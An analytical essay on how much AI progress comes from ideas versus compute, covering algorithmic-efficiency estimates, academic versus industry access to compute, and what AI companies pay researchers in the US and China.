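The largest estimates come from measuring how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute identified the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and tracked how that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. It fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how he combined the levels. He expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with a range from 2 to 200.

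Catching up is easier than leading because a small model can learn from a large one's answers, a technique called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of BERT's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. Scher's rate is therefore better evidence of how fast a lead disappears than of how fast people have ideas. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute could match today's best model in about nine months at Scher's rate of 20-fold a year.

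This kind of estimate can also be badly wrong when there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Ho notes that this roughly fivefold efficiency gain in a month implies a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) separated compute from methods more carefully. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale for 179 models. They then measured what compute alone adds by comparing models within each of three Llama families, where the training recipe stayed the same. They attributed the rest of the improvement among leading models to better methods, with a central estimate of sixfold a year. But the estimate is fourfold using one Llama family and twentyfold using another, and the calculation assumes that gains don't depend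 on scale.

The table lists the main estimates in order. The figure for Mertens and colleagues is based on their 7.5-fold gain over roughly 20 months, the time between the midpoints of their first and last periods.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core learning methods since 2018, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla | about 1.3 |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, 2019–2025, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57 |
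| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining methods, 2012–2023, at growing compute | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress that developers shared, 2022–2025 | about 3.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models on many benchmarks | 6 |
| Ho's best guess, for Epoch AI | All training, including reinforcement learning | 10 |
| MIRI | The cheapest model at each level of capability | 16–60 |

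Ho gives his own best guess an 80 percent range of 2 to 50, and says it might change from day to day.

### Whether more compute makes good ideas easier to spot

The Forethought essay argues that growing compute probably reduces the taste researchers need to recognise ideas whose advantage grows with scale. Its example is a world in which nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. With today's compute, a good transformer would beat an LSTM by a factor of 1,000 and even a badly built one might win by a factor of 100, so the first person to try one could hardly miss the advantage. In 2017 the advantage was smaller and took more skill to recognise.

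That only works for people who can test at large scale. Everyone else has to guess which small results will hold at large scale, and the guesses are often wrong. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Small tests could also lead people to reject a method that would beat its rivals in a large one. A lab that can run only a few large tests still needs someone to choose them well.

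Forethought also thinks that Gundlach and colleagues understated how much gains depend on scale. They gave mixture-of-experts designs a fixed gain of 2, but one later study estimates a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and another estimates 20 at 10²⁰. These estimates differ widely, though both studies find that the gain grows with compute.

Tom Davidson argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that this matters less than it seems to. He wants to know how fast methods would improve if AI systems took over the research while compute stayed fixed. An estimate that starts from LSTMs includes the effect of a decade of growing compute. But he guesses that AI companies compare each year's methods with the previous year's, which leaves much less time for growing compute to inflate the result.

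In his made-up example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the measured gain is a factor of 3.3. To remove the effect of scale, the company could run the 2026 methods on 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that result, the gain is a factor of 2.5. About three quarters of the gain, on a log scale, remains without extra compute.

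Davidson's calculation is more relevant to careers than a comparison with LSTMs, because an employer cares what a researcher's ideas are worth at the compute it has now or will have next year. But he doesn't have the companies' real figures, and asks the companies to publish them. If the real figure without extra compute were 1.2 instead of 2.5, his conclusion would fail.

### What has happened since March 2025

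Mertens and colleagues used data that end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which developers train with a lot of reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. When they added the ten reasoning models they had excluded, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though still most of it. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some tests as they would have from ten times the pretraining compute.

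The studies by Gundlach's team and by Patel and Han measure progress by pretraining loss, so they miss one of the most important recent ideas, reinforcement learning. This stage comes after pretraining and doesn't affect pretraining loss, as Jared Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute, so it would be wrong to credit the whole gain to cleverness.

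Progress in pretraining has also sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, draws on figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. On a fixed sample of the company's own code, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

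*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the LessWrong user gw, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its new model in the spring of 2026 combined two years of accumulated research with the first of several larger runs. That would explain the model's gains without requiring a sudden burst of new ideas, such as one produced by AI systems helping with research. If gw is right, delayed ideas and delayed compute arrived in the same few months, and the loss curve can't show how much each contributed.

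Magic, a small coding company, has produced the clearest recent case of ideas replacing compute. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that matches the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, before any reinforcement learning, with about a fiftieth of the training compute, at a cost of around $500,000. A run ten times larger then beat every public base model on tests of how well they predict text. If rivals' compute grew fivefold a year, Magic's stayed the same, and nobody copied its methods, rivals would need about two years and five months to make up a factor of 50, though Magic is already planning larger runs.

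## Research careers without large amounts of compute

Magic's $500,000 training run was cheap for an AI company, but few university groups could afford one. Companies now build nearly all of the largest models. But most published research still comes from people with a handful of chips, and some of it is influential. A clever person's prospects without a large budget therefore depend on what they want to influence.

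### How companies took over the largest models

In the early 2010s, university teams built about 65 percent of the models that used the most compute. By the early 2020s, their share had fallen to about 10 percent. Companies working alone built 81 percent of these models in 2022. These figures come from *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024), which covers 650 notable models and counts those in the top quarter for compute among models of their time.

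The gap has not closed since. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them alone and five with universities, while a university working alone built one. Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, so the count isn't exhaustive, but a different selection would hardly reverse the result.

The gap between companies and universities is smaller for ordinary research projects. Besiroglu and colleagues looked at the hardware reported in 2,333 papers at NeurIPS in 2021. Teams with company authors used hardware about five times as powerful on average, and around 30 percent of them had more than the best-equipped university team, but others had no more than a typical academic. Universities face a staffing obstacle as well as a financial one, because large clusters need dedicated engineers and doctoral students usually work alone or in small teams.

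AI researchers have followed the compute to industry. Neil Thompson, who wrote an influential 2023 paper on this shift with Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, told MIT Sloan that academics are getting "priced out". The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who took jobs in industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to almost 70 percent in 2020.

More recent figures show a partial reversal. Stanford HAI reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who stayed in academia rose from 79 in 2022 to 145 in 2024, while the number who went into industry rose only from 280 to 288. Industry's share fell from 77 to 65 percent. These counts don't show whether more graduates preferred universities or companies stopped increasing their hiring of new PhDs.

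Governments have begun to provide compute for academics, though little compared with the world's total. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that the first six resources in an American pilot programme were equivalent to about 5,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so those six resources would be about 0.03 percent of it.

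### Researchers who say compute isn't the main problem

In 2022, CSET surveyed AI researchers in the United States about what held them back, and it published the results the following year as *The Main Resource is the Human*. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes how CSET compiled contact details for about 27,000 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences, and for about 3,900 people in AI jobs at companies. The survey received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. If CSET wrote to all of them, fewer than 2 percent answered. Two thirds of those who finished the survey worked in academia.

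The table gives the percentage of respondents who chose each answer. For the second question, "people" means hiring researchers or programmers, and for the last two it means having more researchers in the field.

| Question | People | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to your most significant project (for people: specialised knowledge, talent or skills) | 90 | 52 | 51 |
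| What you would spend money on first if your budget doubled | 52 | about 20 | about 20 |
| Strongly agree that it drove AI progress in the past decade | 32 | 59 | 47 |
| Strongly agree that it will drive progress in the next decade | 35 | 40 | 44 |

Respondents gave compute the most credit for the field's past progress but ranked talent far higher in their own work. They also expected ideas to matter more in future, with 53 percent strongly agreeing that better algorithms would drive future progress, compared with 31 percent for past progress.

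Over the previous two years, 43 percent of survey respondents had never rejected a project for lack of compute. But 76 percent had at least sometimes revised one for that reason, so many were adapting their projects rather than giving them up. One respondent said they deliberately chose projects that didn't need more resources, and that there were "several lifetimes worth of projects in these areas". The survey shows that researchers can find plenty to do with the compute they have, but not whether they would have chosen the same questions with a thousand times more.

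Academics and company researchers reported similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive projects. But an hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a new one, so the similar totals are compatible with the fivefold difference in hardware at NeurIPS. The people who used the most compute worried most about getting enough, especially the academics among them.

The high rating for talent is weak evidence that talent gives anyone an advantage. Experts have an obvious reason to think expertise matters, and a skill can be essential to a project even if every competitor has it. The answers about budgets are more convincing because respondents had to choose between people and machines.

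A larger problem is that the survey took place before ChatGPT. Its lead author, Micah Musser, wrote an opinion article about the survey that urged policymakers to respond to the whole AI field and not just to "a few important but anomalous language models". That was a fair description of the field in 2022, when papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include GPT and Llama, made up 2 percent of accepted papers at eight leading conferences. By 2024 the share had risen to 35 percent, according to *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

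### What a typical paper uses

Even among papers on foundation models, most projects are small. Hao and colleagues collected 5,889 accepted papers on these models, used a language model to extract details of the hardware, and surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers. The median paper used four GPUs and had five authors. A few projects used far more GPUs, which raised the mean to 46. In the survey, the median project took 123 days.

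Four A100s, the chip these papers used most, could do about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP in 123 days of continuous use at 30 percent of their peak speed. That is about 1/125,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4, but 400 times the compute of one of the training runs in Patel and Han's comparison of data and recipes. A typical project therefore can't come close to training a leading model, but it can run hundreds of small experiments.

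The figures are rough because only about 17 percent of papers reported how many GPUs they used. Among first authors whose answers Hao and colleagues could compare with their papers, 46 percent had used more GPUs than the paper reported. Some of the extra GPUs were used for experiments left out of the paper, so published figures understate the compute needed to find a publishable result.

Universities also produce most of the highly cited AI research. Stanford HAI lists the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year, and the number from companies working alone fell from 17 for 2021 to six for 2024. Google contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, so Stanford HAI must count joint work separately. The fall may also reflect companies publishing less of what they know.

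### Why the link between compute and citations is hard to interpret

Hao and colleagues found that institutions with more computing power tended to produce more cited papers. The link was modest when they counted GPUs and stronger when they accounted for chip speed. The same pattern could appear even if compute had no effect, so it doesn't show that a researcher who got more chips would have more influence.

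Suppose there are 100 papers from famous laboratories, which get 60 citations each, and 100 from unknown ones, which get 20 each. Extra GPUs make no difference to either figure. But 80 of the famous laboratories' papers use many GPUs, compared with 20 of the others. The papers with many GPUs then average

(80 × 60 + 20 × 20) / 100 = 52 citations

while the papers with few GPUs average 28. Compute looks as if it nearly doubles a paper's citations, when all of the difference comes from the laboratory's fame.

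Fame is only one possible explanation for the link between compute and citations. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that papers funded by large technology companies get more citations, but such funding often comes with well-known colleagues and publicity as well as computing power. Popular work can also lead to more compute, because it makes it easier for a group to raise money for chips. Some of the link is probably causal but limited to certain kinds of work. A team that trains and releases a model is cited by the people who use it, but those citations are little evidence of how much extra compute would help someone studying how models fail.

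Looking only at accepted papers can also hide a benefit of compute. If reviewers accept papers that have either an excellent idea or an impressive experiment, the small projects they accept will have better ideas than average. These projects may then do as well as the large ones, even though they would have done better with more chips.

Hao and colleagues could get rejected papers from only one of the eight conferences, ICLR. The 613 rejected or withdrawn papers used less compute on average than the accepted ones, but the two distributions were very similar. The paper's conclusion that access to GPUs makes publication in top venues more likely is stronger than this comparison supports.

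Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, looked for causal evidence in the timing of deep learning's success, which few people had anticipated. In 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, they found that large technology companies and the top 50 universities increased their presence at the major AI conferences after 2012. The timing makes it less likely that their presence would have grown anyway. But besides compute, these institutions had famous researchers, and the companies had huge private datasets. Deep learning made both more valuable at the same time.

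A better test would compare researchers who narrowly won an allocation of compute with those who narrowly missed one. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) used a similar approach to study publications. It compared people whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar people whose papers it rejected, and found that a publication raised the chance of moving to a top firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. None of the studies of compute includes a comparison as good as this.

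### What people can do with a few chips

Most researchers with small budgets study models that others have trained. In Hao and colleagues' collection, 49 percent of papers looked at how finished models perform or run, 36 percent at adapting them, and only 13 percent at pretraining. This practice began before ChatGPT. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

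The arrangement saves academics a lot of money, but it leaves them dependent on what companies release. Of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's list for 2025, developers offered 45 through an interface that lets outsiders query a model without seeing its weights. They did not release the training code for 80 of the 95.

Researchers who work on evaluation have the least trouble showing that their results hold at scale. Someone who designs a revealing test, such as the sentence about the keys to the cabinet, can run it on the largest available model for a small fee, though the next model may pass it. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a network, usually need its weights. They can study an open model in detail but may have no way to check whether a closed one works the same way.

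Theory needs almost no compute until someone has to show that it applies to real networks. Diaz-Rodriguez's *Position*, which argues for research led by ideas, gives several examples. One is a proof that an infinitely wide network trains like a much simpler model, in which the features stay fixed and only their weights change. Researchers then trained ordinary image networks alongside their simplified versions, and the two made similar predictions early in training, as the theory implied. The match should be better in wider networks and should fade once a network starts to learn new features. Learning features is deep learning's main advantage, so the theory describes the part of training before that advantage appears.

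Another of Diaz-Rodriguez's examples, mixup, has carried over better to large models, including those for vision and speech. It blends two training examples, say 70 percent of a cat picture and 30 percent of a dog picture, and trains the network to answer "70 percent cat, 30 percent dog". When the examples are points on a plane, a plot shows the boundary between the two classes getting straighter. Diaz-Rodriguez picked these successes to support an argument, so they show that an idea developed with little compute can work at scale, but not how often this happens.

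Research on efficient training is the hardest kind to do with little compute, because its results matter mainly if they hold for large models. In a good recent example, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) used only eight V100 chips for their final runs. Their result had influence, since Ho, Forethought and Davidson all later discussed it.

No one yet knows whether the transformer's advantage over the LSTM keeps growing at scale. An obvious check would be to train one LSTM with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget to which the team extended its curves. At the working speed that Epoch AI assumes for a V100, this would take the team's eight chips about 16 months. With 4,096 such chips, it would take about a day, or somewhat longer in practice because LSTMs are hard to spread across many processors. The team had a good question and a sensible experiment but lacked the compute that would let an AI company get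 the answer over a weekend.

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, can afford to train larger models. Its Olmo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 and gets comparable results on several benchmarks. Stanford HAI credits this entirely to carefully selecting and cleaning the data, though reinforcement learning probably helped too. The result suggests that work on data, which people can begin with small experiments, still helps at 32 billion parameters. But training a model of that size on four V100s would take about 26 years, even with only 20 training tokens per parameter.

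### Whether a PhD is still worth it

In 2016, the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár told newcomers that deep learning was too easy to set them apart. He revisited this advice in 2026, listing which of his predictions had failed and explaining why he now doubts that a PhD is the best choice.

The 2016 advice was reasonable at the time. That same year, Saon and colleagues asked whether speech recognition still needed experts. Training a standard network on a few graphics cards was easy, but training a very large one on thousands of processors turned out to be difficult. People who had learned the easier skill in 2016 were well placed to learn the harder one. A skill that takes a few months to learn can still be valuable to people who have it before demand rises.

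Doubts about the PhD are understandable because frontier compute grows so much in five years, while a student will probably have only a few GPUs. Working at a company that trains large models also provides experience that a university can't. Yet in the CSET survey, most academics didn't name compute as a major factor that could make them leave for industry.

Researchers who leave academia for industry usually give up some public influence. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* summarises a study of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States over two decades. After moving permanently, researchers published 65 percent fewer papers a year on average and filed far more patents. They may have had more influence on products that millions of people use, but other researchers could learn less from them.

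There is little good evidence on what a PhD adds to someone's prospects. Miserocchi and colleagues found a modest benefit from a publication, but a person can in principle publish without a doctorate. Figures on where graduates go leave out everyone who took a job instead of enrolling. Measuring the value of the degree would require comparing similar people who did and didn't take a PhD place, and none of these studies does that.

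The choice is therefore clearest at the extremes. Someone who wants to learn how to train frontier models and already has an offer from a company that does it would give up a lot by spending five years elsewhere. The loss would be much smaller for someone who wants to prove theorems about sparse parity, because a problem with 50 input bits fits on an ordinary computer, and few places other than universities will pay a person to think about it for five years.

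## What AI companies pay researchers for

AI companies spend far more on computers than on people, yet they pay their people extremely well. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its employees cost $1.7 billion, an average of $106,920 each per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). Such high pay would be hard to explain if compute had made skill unnecessary. But high pay can reward an idea, a technical skill, knowledge of a rival's methods or a famous name, and some of these keep their value better than others.

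### When more compute makes a researcher more valuable

Two inputs are substitutes if a company can easily replace one with more of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Research labour and compute could be either. A careful researcher may need half as many experiments, which saves compute, but someone eventually has to test an idea about large networks on a large network.

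Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the amount of research a company gets done, K is its research compute, L is its research labour, and γ is the weight on compute. If labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, the company uses about σ percent more compute per worker. Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

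Suppose γ is one half and the company starts with one unit of each input, so F = 1. With σ = 2, the formula becomes ((√K + √L) / 2)², and with σ = 0.5 it becomes 2KL / (K + L). The table shows what happens when compute grows 100-fold and the staff stays the same.

| | Substitutes (σ = 2) | Complements (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Research output | 30.25 | 1.98 |
| Value of a little extra labour, compared with before | 5.5 times | 3.9 times |
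| Labour's share, if each input earns what it adds | 9% (was 50%) | 99% (was 50%) |
| Effect of then doubling labour | +8% | +98% |

Extra labour becomes more valuable in both cases, but the company could more easily do without it if the inputs are substitutes. Buying 8.5 percent more compute would then have the same effect as doubling the research staff. If the inputs are complements, no amount of compute would have that effect, because one unit of labour limits output to 2.

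These figures measure research, not money. When compute makes a result easy for anyone to get, people pay less for it, which is how the bar detector for handwritten 7s lost its value.

### Two estimates from the same data

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It uses 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year, to measure how compute per employee changed as compute got cheaper relative to wages. The estimate is σ = 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

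When they then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate of σ became −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

The same facts can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to a researcher's salary, and a company gives each researcher 1,000 times as much of it. Since 10³ = 1,000, σ appears to be 3. But suppose the company's largest models have also grown 1,000-fold. Each researcher can then run only as many full-size experiments as before, and each experiment costs 100 times as much relative to a salary. The number of experiments per researcher hasn't changed despite this hundredfold rise in relative price, so σ appears to be 0.

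The data for the second estimate are particularly weak. Whitfill and Wu had only one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This holds the number of full-size experiments constant, which they warn could make the estimate badly wrong. Their headcounts also include sales and operations staff. The first estimate has somewhat better data, but if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for model size shouldn't have changed the answer.

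The version with complements seems closer to how the work is done, since many ideas look good in small experiments and then fail in large ones. But the numbers don't establish it. Two later papers, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), still treat strong complementarity as only a possibility.

Whitfill and Wu's second model also includes skill at predicting full-size results from smaller experiments. If researchers can do this with experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as fixed, but some people are probably better at it than others, and a company with a lot of compute has good reason to find them.

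### What a 1 percent saving is worth

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. A change that let the company do the same work with 1 percent less compute and infrastructure would save about $400 million a year, as much as it spends on roughly 310 average employees. The saving could be larger because the company could give up its most expensive compute first. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that compute bought under short-term commitments costs Anthropic significantly more than compute under its multi-year deals.

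However, few discoveries would apply to the whole $40 billion. Part of it pays for answering customers' questions, and a better training method may not affect that part.

One person's share of a saving is also hard to estimate. Suppose 20 people found it together, and a colleague would have found it three months later anyway. The team has then given the company three extra months of savings, worth $100 million, or $5 million per person.

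The company doesn't have to pay them even that much. Once the change is in place, the saving continues whether or not the team stays, so their pay depends mainly on what other companies would offer them. If the method has spread, rivals won't pay for it, and competition may force companies to pass much of the saving on to customers. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, according to Nolan.

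Avoiding losses can be worth as much as finding savings. 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, compares high pay to insurance. A failed run on tens of thousands of chips can waste tens of millions of yuan (about US$0.14 each) or more within days, so preventing one such failure may justify several years of a researcher's salary.

### The stars and everyone else

In mid-2025, when Meta was recruiting for a new superintelligence laboratory, the press reported signing bonuses of up to $100 million. According to 宁, OpenAI's Sam Altman said Meta was making offers, and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann said the offers were real, and cheap compared with the value at stake. Meta spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of pay.

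Meta made an even larger offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. It could have reached $1.5 billion with maximum bonuses and excellent stock performance, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). Tulloch turned it down, joined Meta some months later for an undisclosed amount, and announced in September 2026 that he was leaving.

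These cases are little guide to what ordinary researchers earn. Anthropic's filing covers everyone at the company, about 5,300 people. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*, notes that stock made up $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion in quarterly staff costs, which leaves about $450,000 a year per person in salary, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. Kabir takes the high average as a sign that the money isn't limited to a handful of famous recruits, but the average doesn't prove this, since 50 people receiving $10 million of stock each per quarter would account for nearly half of the stock expense. Advertised salaries, however, suggest that ordinary technical staff are very well paid. Anthropic's job listing *Research Engineer, Pretraining* gives a range of $350,000 to $850,000.

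In China, pay falls into fairly distinct levels, according to 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, which draws on headhunters and company employees.

| Group | Size | Yearly pay in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Most sought-after researchers | A few in each company's model team | Up to 100 million or more |
| Stars known across the industry | 10–20 per large company | Over 10 million |
| Top new graduates | Dozens per company | 5 million or more |
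| Ordinary researchers | The largest group | 2–3 million |

Doctoral interns in core areas can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, whereas two years earlier they averaged about 10,000 yuan a month. These figures are rough. 宁 uses similar figures only to indicate scale, because the companies haven't confirmed them.

Jobs can be scarce even when pay is high. In 凤凰网's *前字节、美团招聘负责人：给顶尖大模型人才开1亿元年薪“不贵”* (2026), Wei Xiaokang, a former head of recruitment at ByteDance and Meituan who now runs an AI start-up, describes how demand for new researchers fell sharply. In 2023 and 2024, when many Chinese companies were building large models, a new PhD with no experience could earn 3 to 4 million yuan. By 2026 only a few companies were still competing, and some graduates with papers at top conferences and internships at leading developers couldn't get interviews.

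Wei still thinks 100 million yuan is a reasonable price for a top researcher, because companies spend tens of billions of yuan on training and a more efficient team could decide whether a model succeeds. But he thinks only people who can open up new directions are scarce. He says that even the top hundred or so specialists in general-purpose models are now more than companies need, and that many excellent people in that field only implement details.

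### What the highest offers buy

Researchers in China call much of this knowledge a "recipe". It covers how large to make the model, how to mix the data, which training route to take and which tricks matter. According to the 华尔街见闻 report, someone who has been through the failed attempts can help a new employer catch up without repeating them. One headhunter estimates that only about 200 people in China could lead a large pretraining run.

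Most of those people had to work somewhere with thousands of chips to learn this, so their high pay reflects access to hardware as well as talent. An equally able researcher at a small university had no way to get the same experience.

Recipes spread when people change jobs. Zhou Chang, who had worked on models for text and images at Alibaba, joined ByteDance in 2024 for pay in the tens of millions of yuan, and the report credits the move with a rapid breakthrough there. ByteDance also had a lot of compute and many other good researchers, so the effect of hiring him is hard to isolate. Some candidates describe their team's methods during job interviews, so a rival can learn part of a recipe without hiring anyone.

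A company that buys a recipe can't expect to keep it to itself for long. By one count that 宁 cites, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. In the same source, researchers' median tenure at Anthropic is 0.8 years, but that is mostly because the company's research staff grew by about 150 percent in a year, so at least 60 percent had been there for less than a year.

Reputation is worth money on its own, especially to investors who can't judge the research. Sutskever's SSI raised billions before it had a product. Liu Yu, a former research director at the Chinese company SenseTime, ran training on more than 4,000 GPUs in 2024, when few people had experience on that scale. After he left to start a company, so many investors approached him that he turned most of them away. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues to start a company.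 Investors back such people before anyone knows whether their next idea works, but they may be right to, since a good record is some evidence of judgement and a famous founder finds it easier to recruit.

宁 argues that companies bid according to what they would lose if a rival hired the person. If so, the extra pay depends on the industry's current bottleneck and disappears when the bottleneck moves, even if the person is as able as ever. This fits well with the reversal Wei describes, in which competitors left the market and demand for graduates fell, though the graduates had presumably not become any worse. Pay also depends on the buyers' finances, and 宁 expects it to adjust if the largest cloud companies, which plan to spend over $700 billion on data centres and chips in 2026, have to cut back.

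Nobody seems to have measured how much of a star's pay comes from each of these sources. One could track the job offers made to people who leave a frontier lab and spend a year or two away from frontier work. If the offers fell quickly, employers had mostly been paying for recent knowledge of methods. If they stayed high, skill or reputation would be a better explanation.

### What ordinary hiring asks for

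Engineering matters more in advertised jobs. One Anthropic advert, with a salary of $315,000 to $340,000, lists sample projects such as preparing large datasets, spreading training over thousands of GPUs and keeping it going when hardware fails. Only one of the projects, comparing how efficiently different transformers use compute, resembles the experiments in published research on algorithmic progress.

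In another advert, with base pay of $280,000 to $425,000, Anthropic says that strong candidates need no formal qualifications, academic research experience or publications, though it mentions distributed systems and several programming tools. In a third, with pay starting at $500,000, it counts influential publications as a possible advantage, alongside deep infrastructure expertise, and welcomes senior people from other technical fields. A famous paper may well help a candidate get an interview even when publications aren't among the stated criteria.

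Most openings at frontier AI companies aren't in research, according to Denain and Hutcheson's analysis of listings from early March 2026 (*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, 2026).

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work | 31% | 28% |
| of which helping customers adopt AI | 11% | 17% |
| Research | 12% | 7% |

OpenAI's 21 chip-related jobs made up 3 percent of its listings, which implies about 700 listings in total and around 50 in research. This suggests that someone who understands models well enough to make them useful to a hospital or a bank has more openings to choose from than someone who wants to design models. The number of actual research jobs may differ, because one listing can lead to several hires or none, and companies approach star researchers directly.

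### How quickly technical skills lose value

The history of AI researchers' pay is too short to show how it changes over a career, but economists have studied technical graduates more generally. Deming and Noray (2018), in *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, found that graduates in applied science and technology start with a large pay advantage over comparable graduates in other subjects, but that this advantage falls by more than half in the first decade of work. Their salaries can still rise during that time.

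*Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) used job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how quickly each occupation's required skills changed. It describes the return to experience as a race between learning on the job and skills becoming obsolete. Earnings rise less with age in occupations whose requirements change quickly, and graduates tend to move into slower-changing occupations as they gain experience.

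A simplified version of that race shows why speed of learning can matter more than long experience. Suppose a worker gains 10 units of useful skill every year, while a fraction δ of the existing stock becomes useless. After t years, the worker has

10 × (1 − (1 − δ)^t) / δ

units. The last column of the table shows how long a newcomer who learns twice as fast would need to match someone with 20 years of experience.

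| Skill lost each year | After 10 years | After 20 years | Time for the fast learner to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 128 | 7.5 years |
| 20% | 45 | 49 | 3 years |

In the fast-changing field, the second decade of experience adds almost nothing. Rapid change hurts the expert but helps a clever newcomer, at least until another newcomer arrives. Real skills decay at different rates. A particular way of splitting documents for a chatbot may be useless within two years, while the ability to tell a bug from a bad idea should last much longer.

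Deming and Noray studied graduates in general, and their data end before ChatGPT, so their figure doesn't apply directly to AI researchers. Machine learning has probably changed faster than most of the jobs they studied, which suggests that someone entering now should not assume a high starting salary will rise steadily. A job that teaches new skills may be worth more over ten years than one that pays better for skills the person already has.

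Stock made up about two thirds of Anthropic's employee costs in the third quarter. 宁 points out that options in a private company are worth only what an outside buyer will eventually pay, and that ordinary employees' options can end up worthless when a larger company hires away a start-up's leaders instead of buying it.

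## Can AI systems do the part of research that still needs judgement?

The ability to tell a bug from a bad idea will stay valuable only while AI systems lack it. By late 2026, the best model could design small experiments more efficiently than experts, but agents did badly on whole projects. How safe research judgement is as a speciality therefore depends on which part of it someone is good at.

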